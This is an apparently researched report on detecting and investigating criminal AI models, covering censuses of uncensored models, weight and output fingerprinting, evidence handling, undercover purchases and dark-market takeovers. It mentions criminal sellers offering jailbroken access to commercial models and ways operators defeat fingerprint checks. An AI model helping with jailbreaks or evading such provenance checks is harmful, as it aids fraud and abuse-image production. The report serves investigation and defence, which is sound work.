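Reviewing all the flagged uploads would take one analyst about six months of full-time work, and only 16% of them are of interest. The same classifier would be right about 95% of the time on a test set in which half the models are uncensored. Precision on a balanced test set, such as the one Lin and colleagues used, is therefore a poor guide to an analyst's workload.

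The assumptions are realistic. Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were about 0.4% of Hugging Face, while Lin and colleagues' list was closer to 2% of the language models there. Lin and colleagues' two readers took seven days to review the 1,045 GitHub repositories. If they worked eight-hour days, they spent a combined six minutes or so reading each repository, so the assumed ten minutes leaves some time to write up the result.

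A second filter, which might check a flagged model's parent and what else the uploader has published, can sharply reduce the work. If it keeps 90% of the hits and only 10% of the false alarms, 846 hits and 495 false alarms remain. Analysts then need about 224 hours for review, and 63% of what they read is of interest. The second filter also removes 94 hits, which brings the total missed to 154 out of 1,000.

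Those savings depend on the two filters making different mistakes. If both rely on the uploader's description, a misleading description will probably cause the same mistake in both. A second filter that removed only half the false alarms would leave about 550 hours of review.

"Of interest" is also a loose standard. If it means uncensored, and only one uncensored model in a hundred deserves a police officer's attention, reviewers would find about nine such models in the original 980 hours. A body that only wants to follow trends can avoid most of this work by checking a sample. But someone has to look at an account's files before the body reports that account to a platform or the police.

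### What a census misses

A census of public pages leaves out private repositories, files people send each other directly, anything done on a home computer, and models on sites nobody has searched. Lin and colleagues looked for the Hugging Face models in their study on five other platforms and found a third of them. They matched names and authors, so they would have missed any copy under a new name.

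Non-English material is easy to undercount. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, and some of 10a Labs' searches for Chinese and Japanese terms reached that limit. Splitting each search into short date ranges would recover many of the missing results.

Commercial use is hard to trace even when the service is public. Lin and colleagues found 188 websites that appeared to offer uncensored text generation, but could identify the underlying models for only 65 of them. One service had renamed its models, hiding their origins. Download counts, already a poor measure of use, were missing for about 10% of the repositories Sokhansanj studied.

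The most serious omission is image generators. All three studies cover language models, but the clearest tool offences in Britain and the new EU directive concern models that make abuse images. A police unit relying on these surveys would have a detailed list of mostly lawful models and almost no information about the ones it could prosecute people for. It would need a separate census of image models and adapters, and it would need legal advice to build one because the sample images on some pages may be illegal to view or store.

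### Whether to act against the largest redistributors

10a Labs describes redistribution as the narrowest point in the supply chain and suggests that changes there would affect availability more than removing originals. The concentration is real. Sokhansanj did not crawl known producers, which could have exaggerated the pattern, and still found that one account hosted 18.5% of the repositories and had 21.5% of recorded downloads. The same account tops the 10a Labs list. The five most downloaded accounts had 60.6% of all downloads and the top 20 had 85.8%. (The article's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, which can't be right, because that would be about 65 accounts.)

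It is less clear how much people depend on the copies. In Sokhansanj's data, compressed models are 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. The 10.1% is probably too low, because an account known mainly for compressed copies received 21.5% of downloads. The likely explanation is that Sokhansanj treated any model without a compression label as uncompressed. Closing the redistributors may therefore affect more users than the 10.1% suggests.

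If a platform removed the three largest redistributors, the originals and 3,959 compressed copies would remain by 10a Labs' count, more than one copy for every original. Replacements would also be easy to make, because much of the copying is already automated and Hugging Face itself offers a service that compresses models for users. The developer of the tool behind the recent surge told NPR about work to keep it available if platforms start removing uncensored models.

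One of the three accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. This could have been a useful test, but 10a Labs does not measure how many copies survived elsewhere, whether other accounts took its place or whether downloads fell. A census with weekly snapshots could have measured all three, and it would be worth having one in place before the next large account disappears.

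Removal would also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. The third-largest redistributor has published more than 26,000 models, only 364 of which are on the uncensored list. 10a Labs puts the uncensored share of that account's output at 6%, but 364 out of 26,000 is about 1.4%, so its figures for the other accounts need checking too. The two largest accounts apparently publish mostly uncensored models, but a platform that bans them would be enforcing its own rules rather than the law.

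Acting against redistributors might not affect the applications. Of the applications that 10a Labs found, 43% mention one registry, a catalogue from which users can install a model with a single command, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, as that registry matured and before the surge in new models. The registry may therefore matter more than the redistributors to anyone worried about malicious software.

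Monitoring the large redistributors is more useful than closing them. The biggest runs a public request system with about 3,000 discussions, which could show analysts early on which models people want. If one of these accounts copies an unlawful file, a notice identifying that file can get it removed. On the present evidence, banning the accounts would probably interrupt the trade only briefly, and the monitoring body would lose its best view of it.

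## Examining a suspect model

A census mostly records what uploaders write about their models, and uploaders may be mistaken or lying. Before police charge anyone or ask a platform to remove a file, an examiner has to establish what the model is, where it came from and what it can do. This is easier with a file, because the examiner can compare its weights directly with those of other models, than with a hosted service, where the examiner can see only the model's answers.

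### Matching a file exactly

The quickest check is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from every bit of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. An examiner who has hashed one unlawful adapter can therefore recognise exact copies without opening them, and platforms can exchange hashes of files they have removed. Hugging Face displays the hashes of large files, so analysts can often check for a match without downloading anything.

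Changing a single bit of a file produces a completely different hash, so compressing a model, saving it in another format or editing a label inside the file prevents a match. Two-thirds of the models that 10a Labs counted were compressed copies, and the hash of an original would match none of them. Hashing each block of weights separately would catch a copy with only a new label or a few retrained layers, but not a compressed one, because compression changes nearly all the stored numbers.

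### Tracing a file to its parent

To recognise an altered copy, examiners compare its weights with those of the suspected parent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that each layer of a language model contains thousands of small units in an arbitrary order. The random numbers at the start of training determine which unit does which job. If two models started from different random numbers, unit 5 in one has no special resemblance to unit 5 in the other. Fine-tuning changes each unit only a little, so unit 5 of an altered model still resembles unit 5 of its parent.

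The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other, then measures how well the pairs follow the original order:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / h(h² − 1)

Here h is the number of units and d is the distance between a unit's position and its partner's. If there are four units and each pairs with its counterpart, every d is 0 and r is 1. If units 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with 2, 4, 1 and 3, the squared distances add up to 10 and r is 0, the value expected by chance.

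The test then converts r into a p-value, the probability of seeing agreement at least this strong between unrelated models. The examiner chooses the false-positive rate by setting a threshold. At a threshold of 0.001, about one unrelated pair in 1,000 would look related. Zhu and colleagues tried the method on all 210 pairs of 21 models and found all 69 related pairs, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷. The method worked even on a model that its developer had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in its parent's original training.

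Such tiny p-values are useful because an examiner may need to compare a suspect model with many possible parents. Checking 1,000 candidates at a threshold of 0.001 would produce about one false match. An examiner could set the threshold at one in a billion instead and still catch all 69 related pairs.

A match shows shared ancestry but not which model came first, so examiners also need reliable dates. A maker can also defeat the exact test by reordering the units after fine-tuning, without changing how the model behaves. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that resists this by comparing two parts of each layer that have to be reordered together. It gave near-zero values for every related pair and evenly spread values for the 141 unrelated pairs, but its false-positive rate was measured in experiments, not proven mathematically.

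A monitoring unit also needs a fast way to examine a suspect model. Bin Adil and Aamir's *modelDNA* (2026) describes a free tool that samples a model's weights over the internet and compares the sample with 37 well-known base models. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model in about two minutes. In a test, it identified the correct parent of all 13 altered models and produced no false positives in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. With so few comparisons, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

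The tool can reliably match some compressed copies to their parent models. A 4-bit copy of one model scored 0.998 for similarity to its parent and 0.003 for similarity to an unrelated model of the same shape. At that level of compression, however, examiners can't distinguish a plain copy from a lightly fine-tuned one. The tool found no match for a model whose developer had added layers, and it can't detect distillation, because a model trained on another's answers shares none of its weights. Heavy fine-tuning can also be a problem. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared methods and found that one of the similarity measures the tool uses dropped clearly on some fine-tuned models.

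Merged models, which combine the weights of several parents, are harder to trace. Bin Adil and Aamir estimated the proportions in one three-way merge as 37%, 35% and 29%, close to the 36%, 34% and 30% its maker had published. But they had to supply a list of possible parents, and their tool still labelled the result ambiguous because two of the parents were very similar. Merging also weakens the hidden fingerprints that some developers plant in their models before release. *FPEdit* (2025) reported nearly perfect detection of one such fingerprint when the marked model made up at least 80% of a merge, but 58% detection when it made up 70%.

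All this work concerns language models. An adapter for an image generator has no full weights to compare. The examiner can use the adapter's dimensions and settings file to narrow down which base model it fits, then load the two together to see whether they work.

### Identifying a hosted model from its answers

An examiner who can only send questions to a chatbot can still learn a lot about the model behind it. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models to name a colour, a smell, a poet and so on in one word, and counted how often each model gave each answer. To identify an unknown model, the examiner asks it the same questions and works out which of the 94 was most likely to give those answers.

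For each answer, the estimated probability is (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V). N is the number of times the researcher asked the known model that question, n is how often it gave this answer, and V is roughly the number of different answers from all the models. Suppose the suspect names "petrichor" as a smell. Model A gave that answer six times out of eight, model B never did, and V is 20:

Model A: (6 + 0.1) / (8 + 2) = 0.61

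Model B: (0 + 0.1) / (8 + 2) = 0.01

A is 61 times as likely as B to give that single answer. After 40 answers, the method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Parikh also tested 96 services that run open models for customers, and 92 matched the model they claimed to offer.

Criminal chatbots will probably be harder to identify, because their operators usually add hidden instructions that give them a persona. When Parikh told 14 models "You are Ava, a friendly assistant", identification accuracy using 31 questions, each asked twice, fell from 98% to 86%. Asking each question four times raised it to 91%. A long jailbreak prompt could reduce accuracy more than this short instruction did.

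The method also always returns a model from its list of known models. If Larch is not on the list, the method will return Larch's nearest relative there, which may not be its parent. A monitoring unit should therefore add the most popular uncensored models to the list. This is cheap, since Parikh's whole audit of commercial services cost $7.20.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes another method, which tries to trace an altered model back to its parent. It uses prompts chosen so that a model and its descendants tend to respond alike. Using only the models' answers, it recognised 88% to 94% of the further-trained descendants of two open models and 88% to 97% of their compressed copies, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.6%. It also detected 64 of 70 merged models.

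If police have already bought or seized the file, they can test whether a particular service runs it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a service's answers with those of an authentic copy on the examiner's own machine. A service might run the suspect model for only some customers or requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) could detect a service that diverted 10% of requests to another model with a few hundred test requests.

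These methods produce evidence rather than proof. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models offered by three unofficial resellers and found that 11 failed a fingerprint check. On services whose models the researchers knew, the check had a 3% false-positive rate and a 5% false-negative rate. At that rate of false positives, fewer than one failure would be expected if all 24 models were genuine. Zhang and colleagues write that a match "supports but does not prove" which model is running. The operator can also switch models after the test.

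*Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (Cheung, Dantam and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether the operator of an image service has added an adapter to a known model. The test generates 1,000 images from one prompt and, for each image, estimates the number of independent ways in which similar images vary. It then compares the spread of these estimates with that of the unmodified model. The test recognised the unmodified model every time and detected most samples from four of the five adapters. It failed on the fifth, which was trained on food photographs, probably because the original model already drew food well.

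Distinguishing an adapted model from an unrelated one was harder. The test wrongly identified a later version of the same image generator as a relative of the base model, and it failed to link an adapter trained on satellite images to its parent. Five adapters are too few for a reliable error rate.

### Testing what the model can do

A model card, the description that an uploader publishes with a model, is weak evidence of what the model can do. Usually nobody has checked it, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho describe a service with a criminal-sounding name that mostly bundled other companies' AI tools. Another seller claimed to have raised $3 million from 147 investors, a figure the researchers doubt.

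Examiners need to run the model. Files in some older formats can execute hidden code when opened, so the computer should have no network connection. Examiners should also run the parent model on the same tasks with the same settings, because otherwise they can't tell what the alteration changed.

For Larch, the examiner might request 100 fraudulent messages from both Larch and its parent model. Suppose the parent refuses 70 and Larch refuses five. The 95% confidence interval for Larch's refusal rate is about 2% to 11%, so the difference is clearly real. But it shows only that Larch is uncensored, which is lawful. Reviewers could then rate fraudulent messages and ordinary letters from both models without knowing which model wrote them. If Larch writes better fraudulent messages than its parent but no better ordinary letters, this is some evidence that its maker adapted it for fraud, which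 British prosecutors need to prove.

One test is seldom enough to identify a model. Zhang and colleagues found a reseller whose "GPT-4o-mini" appeared to be a small open model. When they ran that open model themselves, it scored 43% on one set of science questions, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 45%, but on a hard mathematics test it scored 3% and the real one scored 14%. An examiner who used only the science questions might have accepted the seller's claim.

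Knowing which model a service uses doesn't show how capable the service is. Three resellers' versions of one model passed a fingerprint check but answered about 37% of medical questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official service. The resellers may have reduced the model's thinking time to save money. If a case depends on what customers could do with a service, examiners should test the service as sold, including any software around the model.

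### When testing is itself a crime

Any abuse image produced while testing a suspect generator is illegal even if nobody else sees it, whereas sample fraud messages written in a laboratory harm nobody as long as they stay there. Cheung and colleagues test for an adapter by using a prompt based on a sample of the suspected material, then generating 1,000 images from the suspect service and 2.1 million from the original model for comparison. Using this method on an abuse-image adapter could mean producing illegal images in bulk.

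The Protection of Children Act 1978 has a crime-prevention defence for making abuse images. It helps a police examiner with a specific suspect more than a company testing whether its own model could produce them. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the British government said that criminal liability prevented developers from doing such safety testing.

The technology testing defence in the 2026 Act is meant to solve the problem, but it doesn't protect testers automatically. Hanson (2025) explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that a minister can make regulations giving authorised people a defence to specified offences they may commit during testing. The power covers abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. An earlier version of the bill covered only the investigation of abuse-image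 generators, according to a memorandum published by UK Parliament.

The government does not appear to have publicly named any authorised tester yet. Its 2025 announcement gave AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of organisations it could choose, but the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, published after the law passed, refers only to "relevant organisations". The detailed conditions are also unclear, though the minister told the House of Lords that they would be "rigorous", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The government also promised a group of experts to design safeguards that protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal images and support the wellbeing of staff.

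Before testing, a laboratory needs to confirm that the regulations are in force and that it has an authorisation covering the work it plans to do, because good intentions may not protect it. Authorisation alone won't make any company test its models, and the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to go further.

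Examiners can often avoid generating images. If police have seized the maker's computer, they can compare the training images with the Child Abuse Image Database, which holds millions of files from British investigations. Scanning a device takes about 15 seconds. A match would be strong evidence of what the adapter was for. The scan detects only known images, so a person would still have to review any new ones.

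### Keeping evidence that a court can use

An examiner should hash a model file as soon as it arrives, then keep one copy untouched and work on another. A large model often comes in dozens of pieces, each of which needs its own hash. The examiner should also save the settings file, any adapter and the description page, and record the download address, the time and the exact version, because an uploader can change or delete what is online within minutes. Everyone who handles the copies should sign a log. If the defence later questions the file, anyone can calculate the hash again to check that it hasn't changed.

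A hosted service leaves no file to preserve, so the examiner has to record every question and answer, along with the time and the account used. Parikh's audit found a service selling one company's model under the name of another's. On 14 October 2026, Parikh told the provider and the marketplace that listed the service. The provider denied the substitution, but the marketplace found Parikh's requests in its records and reproduced the billing figures that pointed to the substitution. The listing was gone by 20 October. Police should therefore collect their evidence, and ask any cooperative company to preserve its records, before the suspect learns of the investigation.

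Other experts must be able to repeat the tests. With a seized model file, they can use the same software, settings and random numbers. Answers from hosted models vary more. Parikh cites an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, even with its randomness turned off. A second expert should therefore expect to reach the same conclusion, but not necessarily to get identical answers.

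In 2025, an anonymous group published a similarity score of 0.927 between a Huawei model and one from Alibaba, and Huawei denied copying. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7, but people argued over the score for days before anyone compared it with that range. The group's analysis then disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could rerun it.

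American federal courts consider whether an expert's method has a known error rate, and English courts also examine how reliable the method is. Examiners should therefore report the observed results, such as "no false positives in 107 comparisons". They should also explain that a p-value of 0.001 means unrelated models would look at least this similar about once in 1,000 comparisons, not that the defendant has a one in 1,000 chance of being innocent. The p-value also doesn't show who altered the file.

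Prosecutors need other evidence to link a model to its maker. An account record can connect a person to an upload, and a matching hash can connect that upload to a file on the person's computer. But a redistributor or a customer might have the same file. The training data, scripts, logs and half-finished versions saved during training are the best proof that someone made the model, because a buyer would normally have none of them. If the maker rented computing power, the hosting provider's bill should show use at the times recorded in the logs.

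### The criminal chatbot that was a wrapper

A chatbot that Ciancaglini and Sancho investigated shows most clearly why it makes sense to examine a service before acting on it. Its operator charged $300 a month for what was supposedly an uncensored model running on the operator's own servers. The researchers concluded that it was actually a wrapper, a program that passes customers' requests to someone else's model, in this case one or more mainstream commercial models from companies such as Google. The operator had disguised the route the requests took.

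This seems to have been common. At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho found that homegrown models on criminals' own servers were "notably absent" and that most sellers offered jailbroken access to commercial models. They also judged that no downloadable uncensored model was as powerful as the model behind this chatbot. Open models have improved a lot since then, and 10a Labs has found malicious tools that run on them. Investigators in late 2026 therefore have to test whether a new criminal chatbot is a wrapper instead of assuming it is.

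Investigators could begin with Parikh's questions, repeated on different days in case the operator switches between models. They could also ask the chatbot who made it, but the answer is often made up. If the results point to a particular AI company, they can send the chatbot an unusual, harmless sentence and ask the company to search its logs for it. Finding that sentence at the right time would be much stronger evidence than any fingerprint, and would identify the account the operator uses. If the operator buys access through a reseller, the account will be the reseller's, and investigators will have to ask the reseller who sent the request.

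| What runs the chatbot | Whom to contact first | What they may have |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial model, through the operator's account | The AI company | Account details, payments, customers' requests |
| A commercial model, through a stolen account | The AI company and the account's owner | Request logs, signs of how the theft happened |
| An altered open model on a rented server | The hosting provider | Customer record, payments, the model file |

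If the chatbot is a wrapper, there is no illicit model for a model-sharing platform to remove, and seizing the operator's server would yield no weights. The operator may still be guilty of supplying an article for fraud. The AI company whose model it uses becomes the most useful witness and, unlike the maker of an open model, can cut off the service by cancelling the operator's access.

Police should ask the company providing the model to preserve its records before it cancels the operator's access. The operator can probably open another account or switch to another company's model within hours, and a hasty ban would warn them in time to delete their own logs. If the chatbot is helping people commit serious crimes in the meantime, the company may have to cancel access at once and save what records it can.

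## Covert work in forums and dark markets

Examiners can test a model only after someone has found it and obtained a copy or an account. Many criminal sellers advertise in closed forums, dark markets and private chat groups, which a census of public model-sharing sites doesn't cover. Investigators have to join under a false name to see what is offered there, and sometimes they have to buy something.

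Covert work ranges from reading posts to taking over a whole site. The more intrusive methods usually produce better evidence, but they need more authority and can do more harm.

| Method | British police | US private firms | Academics | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading open posts | Usually free to do so; may need a surveillance authorisation | Very little legal risk, except on child-abuse forums | University ethics review | Coming across illegal images |
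| Joining in under a false identity | Undercover authorisation | Legal if the identity is invented and nobody gets help with a crime | Ethics review | Exposure; helping a criminal |
| Test purchase | Undercover authorisation if the officer deals privately with the seller | Legal advice essential | Ethics approval and legal advice | Funding criminals; being cheated |
| Posing as a seller | Undercover authorisation, often with permission to commit a crime | Unsafe | Unsafe | Entrapment |
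| Taking over a site | As above, plus warrants and foreign help | No authority | No authority | Harm to victims while the site is open |

### Reading posts and joining in

British rules are stricter once an officer starts talking to people. The law treats an undercover officer as a covert human intelligence source, someone who forms or uses a relationship to obtain information secretly. Under the UK government's *Covert human intelligence sources revised code of practice*, an officer does not need an undercover authorisation to run a false profile that follows people and likes their posts. An officer who asks to join a closed group run by a suspect will probably need a surveillance authorisation, and will need an undercover authorisation if they then have to talk to the members.

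An undercover authorisation lasts up to twelve months. A force that wants to continue for longer needs approval from a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees covert policing, and then from a chief constable. An officer's earlier time on the same investigation counts towards the twelve months unless the officer has been away from it for at least three years. A monitoring unit would probably keep the same officers in the same forums for years, so it should expect to seek a Judicial Commissioner's approval regularly.

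The force also has to consider any gap in technical skill between the officer and the supervisors. On an AI forum, a supervisor who doesn't understand fine-tuning may not notice that an officer has taught a suspect how to do it. British permission usually protects the officer only under British law, but the forum's servers and members may be in other countries.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence and Purchasing Data* (2020), a researcher who only reads and copies open posts runs practically no risk of federal prosecution. The researcher can use an invented name but shouldn't assume a real person's identity or log in with stolen credentials. Asking general questions is also fairly safe, but it may attract the attention of police watching the same forum. The department suggests that firms write rules for this work,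 keep good records and contact the FBI early.

The risk grows when forum members expect something in return. Some forums make newcomers prove themselves by supplying stolen data or malicious software. A researcher who gives usable advice on a planned break-in could be guilty of aiding it, and an AI analyst who repaired a seller's fine-tuning script to win trust would run a similar risk.

The department's guidance doesn't cover forums that share CSAM, because American law makes it a crime even to access such material intentionally. An AI security firm can watch the market for fraud models, but it has to leave models that generate abuse images to the police and the few organisations with special permission.

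Abuse forums may also set entry tests. Germany changed its law in 2020 so that investigators, with a court's approval, can supply computer-generated abuse images made without using any picture of a real child. In Britain, a senior officer can authorise an undercover officer to commit a crime if this is necessary and proportionate. The force must notify a Judicial Commissioner within seven days, but the undercover officer can act before the commissioner responds, and the police decide how to handle any objection.

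A judge's prior approval would be a better safeguard where abuse images are involved, because police can't recall an image once they have supplied it. Supplying an adapter would be worse, since everyone who received it could make new images. Police should refuse to supply a working adapter, even if that keeps them out of the forum.

### Buying and selling under cover

The British code gives examples of test purchases from tax investigations. An officer who buys one item on an auction site without messaging the seller privately needs no undercover authorisation, but one is needed if investigators send a member of the public to buy from several sites and talk to the sellers as necessary. Criminal AI services often sell through private chat, so buying access to one will usually require an authorisation.

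The US Department of Justice says federal prosecutors haven't typically charged people who merely try to buy back their own stolen data or buy details of a security flaw. The department's guidance doesn't discuss AI models. If the seller is under US sanctions, the Treasury can impose a civil penalty on the buyer, even if the buyer didn't know who the seller was.

Police who buy or sell also have to avoid entrapment. In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords held that police may give a suspect an ordinary opportunity to commit a crime but may not lure people into crimes they would not otherwise commit. An English court can stop a prosecution that results from entrapment.

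American courts ask whether the defendant was already inclined to commit the crime. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents spent 26 months writing to a Nebraska farmer, partly in the name of invented organisations, before he ordered an illegal magazine. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved he was inclined to buy such material before the agents approached him.

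An officer can therefore answer an advertisement for Larch, the hypothetical fraud model, with little legal risk, but one who persuades the maker of a general uncensored model to retrain it for phishing may have created the crime.

Police can also pose as suppliers. In 2018, American investigators announced that agents had spent a year on dark markets posing as money launderers who exchanged drug sellers' cryptocurrency for cash. The operation led to more than 35 arrests. British police have similarly run fake attack-for-hire websites. Officers posing as sellers of an abuse-image adapter wouldn't need to deliver a working one, because English law punishes attempts even when the crime was impossible. Once section 72 is in force, prosecutors could probably charge a buyer who received a useless file with attempting to possess a generator.

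### What researchers got when they bought criminal AI

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented test purchases. Some of the same researchers later counted uncensored models on Hugging Face. For *Malla*, the team searched 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023, and found only 25 that advertised a malicious AI service. These 25 listings promoted 14 services from 11 sellers, at prices from a one-off $5 to $199 a month.

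Of the 212 malicious "underground" services in the study's headline figure, 198 (93%) were chatbots on two public websites where people build AI apps. The researchers counted a chatbot as malicious if at least one of its three answers to a harmful request was usable, which is a low bar.

The university's ethics board approved the purchases under rules that required the researchers to ask for a free sample first and barred them from trying to identify sellers. The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, two for free and seven by paying. Three other sellers took their money and sent nothing, and another ended the deal after the researchers asked what the product could do. A monitoring unit should expect to lose part of its budget to fraud, and its buyers need to sound like customers.

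Most of the services the researchers could trace resold access to commercial models. Source code, network traffic and hosting pages linked four of the nine services to OpenAI's models, and a fifth advertised an uncensored open model. Across all 212 services, the researchers identified eight underlying models.

These services were fragile because they depended on someone else's model. By March 2024 only four of the nine still worked. Three had stopped when OpenAI retired the models behind them, and two when their websites closed. Yet 24 of the 25 advertisements were still online, so counting advertisements would have greatly overestimated the number of working services.

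Revenue figures can mislead too. One well-known service received $28,325 in cryptocurrency in less than two months of 2023. But it was one of the three that took the researchers' money without giving them access, so some of its income probably came from customers it had cheated.

Fakes were still common in 2025 and 2026. Besides the wrapper they exposed, Ciancaglini and Sancho found many copycats using the name of one defunct service. They judged that the market had settled around a few lasting sellers by the end of 2025. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a less settled market, with short-lived rebrands, stolen accounts for mainstream AI services, and prices from a few dozen dollars to thousands. Rapid7 also found altered open-weight models in use.

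Rapid7 sells security products, as does Ciancaglini and Sancho's employer, so both companies benefit when criminal AI sounds alarming. Their finding that many criminal AI products are wrappers or scams goes against that interest and fits the earlier test purchases, so it is fairly believable. Rapid7's broader claim that AI is making criminals faster and more productive is plausible, but Rapid7 gives no measurements to support it.

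### A forum for AI abuse images

The trade in abuse-image models looks different because people give away much of the material. In a technical paper circulated to EU governments, Europol (2026) described a dark-web board devoted entirely to AI-generated CSAM, with more than 165,000 registered accounts on 6 March 2026. How many people use it is unknown, since one person can register several accounts and many accounts may be inactive.

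Europol cites research by an INTERPOL expert group that found dark-web users had mentioned hundreds of adapters and models. Some may be duplicates or may not work, but the figure suggests that the surveys of text models leave out a lot.

Earlier work by the Internet Watch Foundation shows that someone has to look at the material itself, because counting posts can greatly overstate how much of it is illegal. In 2023, the foundation's analysts found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. They assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that nearly 3,000 broke British law.

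According to Europol, a technically skilled minority teaches the rest. These members make adapters, write guides, answer beginners' questions and produce images on request. Most of them can't afford the hardware to fully fine-tune a large model, so they rely on adapters. Users' image prompts have also become more detailed, growing from an average of fewer than 40 words in 2023 to 60 in 2025, which may indicate growing skill.

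The teachers are the obvious people for police to identify first, because removing one could slow down many beginners, although the guides and adapters already in circulation would remain. Europol reports that makers often start out in ordinary AI communities on the open web, so investigators may also be able to find the teachers there. If an adapter on the board has the same hash as a file on a public platform, the platform's upload record could identify a suspect or someone who knows one.

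Members generally prefer to run models on their own computers, where AI companies and hosting providers cannot observe them, but some adapters can still provide leads. Their makers train these on pictures of particular children, including children they know personally. Such an adapter may point to a child in danger and a suspect close to that child, so it deserves attention before a more popular adapter that depicts nobody in particular.

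### How Dutch police took over Hansa

Hansa was Europe's largest dark market, with 3,600 sellers offering mostly drugs. Dutch police secretly ran it for almost a month in 2017. WIRED's *Operation Bayonet* tells the story largely from interviews with two of the officers, and American and German authorities did not comment on their account.

The investigation began in 2016, when a security company found a Hansa test server exposed at a Dutch hosting firm. Police monitored the server's traffic, found the live site's servers and copied their drives. One drive held years of chat between the two administrators, including their full names and one home address.

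The administrators then moved the site, perhaps because the copying had alerted them. Police found it again in April 2017 by tracing a bitcoin payment from an address in the chat logs. The payment had gone through a firm with a Dutch office, and the firm told police that the recipient was a hosting company in Lithuania.

Meanwhile, the FBI told the Dutch that it was about to close AlphaBay, a much larger market. The Dutch realised that many AlphaBay users would move to Hansa, so they decided to take control of Hansa before they arrived.

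On 20 June, German police arrested both administrators at home while their computers were unlocked. The two men were already under investigation for selling pirated e-books, which gave police a cover story for the arrests. Dutch police moved the market to their own servers over three days without users noticing. They then changed the site's code to record passwords and to save messages before encrypting them, which captured many buyers' home addresses. Police also deleted the product photos and made it look like a fault. When sellers uploaded the photos again, location data in the files exposed more than 50 sellers. Another 64 sellers opened a file that sent their network addresses to the police.

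After AlphaBay closed in early July, more than 5,000 people a day registered on Hansa, about eight times the usual number. Petra Haandrikman, who led the Dutch team, told KrebsOnSecurity (2017) that the FBI had wanted the closure to look as if AlphaBay's operators had stolen their customers' money. Users would then think they were moving to a safer market, and lose trust in dark markets altogether when they learned the truth.

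Dutch law required the police to report every sale to Europol, and with about 1,000 sales a day they soon could not keep up, so they stopped new registrations for a while. They closed the market after 27 days and about 27,000 transactions. They had obtained 1,200 bitcoins, data on 420,000 users and at least 10,000 home addresses. By early 2018 they had arrested a dozen leading sellers and visited about 50 buyers to warn them. The US Drug Enforcement Administration helped to follow up the data and announced further visits to suspected buyers in February (DEA, 2018).

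The head of the Dutch unit defended letting the sales continue by saying they would have happened on another market anyway, which is probably true of many of them. But the police ran the site so well that users praised the service, and they accepted thousands of AlphaBay's customers, some of whom might otherwise have bought less for a while.

Hansa stopped selling fentanyl, an especially dangerous opioid, during the operation. WIRED credits the police with the ban, while Haandrikman said a site moderator suggested it and the police supported it. Either way, the ban shows that police running a site can remove its most dangerous goods without revealing themselves.

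### Where Hansa's sellers went

In *Lost in the Dream?*, Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) studied how the operation affected sellers who moved to Dream Market, the largest surviving rival. The Dutch research institute TNO also examined 195 sellers newly registered there. According to WIRED, TNO found that most drug sellers who fled AlphaBay soon reappeared on other markets, while those who fled Hansa either stayed away or changed their identities thoroughly enough to escape recognition.

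SC Magazine reported figures from TNO that seem to conflict with this. Of the users who had moved from the closed markets to Dream Market, 54% had taken no noticeable precautions. Only 14% had changed their usernames, and 26% had changed their encryption settings. The findings are compatible if most of the recognisable newcomers came from AlphaBay. The figures probably exaggerate how careless the sellers were, because a seller who changed everything would have looked like a new one.

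Hansa's takeover therefore seems to have disrupted its sellers more than an ordinary closure would have, at least for a few months. Nicolas Christin, a researcher who tracks dark markets, told WIRED that the takeover caused a lot of upheaval at first but that it was unclear whether the effect lasted.

Markets for stolen data are a closer comparison for AI models because they also sell files. *The network of online stolen data markets* (2023) mapped how sellers moved between such markets before and after a police operation. Shared sellers linked nearly all the markets, directly or indirectly, and sellers kept moving along the same routes after the operation. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to stop the trade, but it helps a monitoring unit predict which forum to watch next.

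### The dispute over Playpen

Playpen was a dark-web site for sharing CSAM, with more than 150,000 accounts. In February 2015 the FBI seized its server and ran the site from a government building in Virginia for almost two weeks. Visitors' real network addresses were hidden, so agents sent code to their computers that transmitted those addresses to the FBI. The FBI searched more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries under a single warrant from a magistrate judge in Virginia.

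Defendants objected that federal rules generally limited a magistrate's warrants to the magistrate's own district. Many courts agreed that the warrant had broken the rules, but appeals courts repeatedly allowed the evidence because agents had relied on the warrant in good faith. Since December 2016, the rules have let a magistrate authorise such a search when suspects have used technology to hide their locations.

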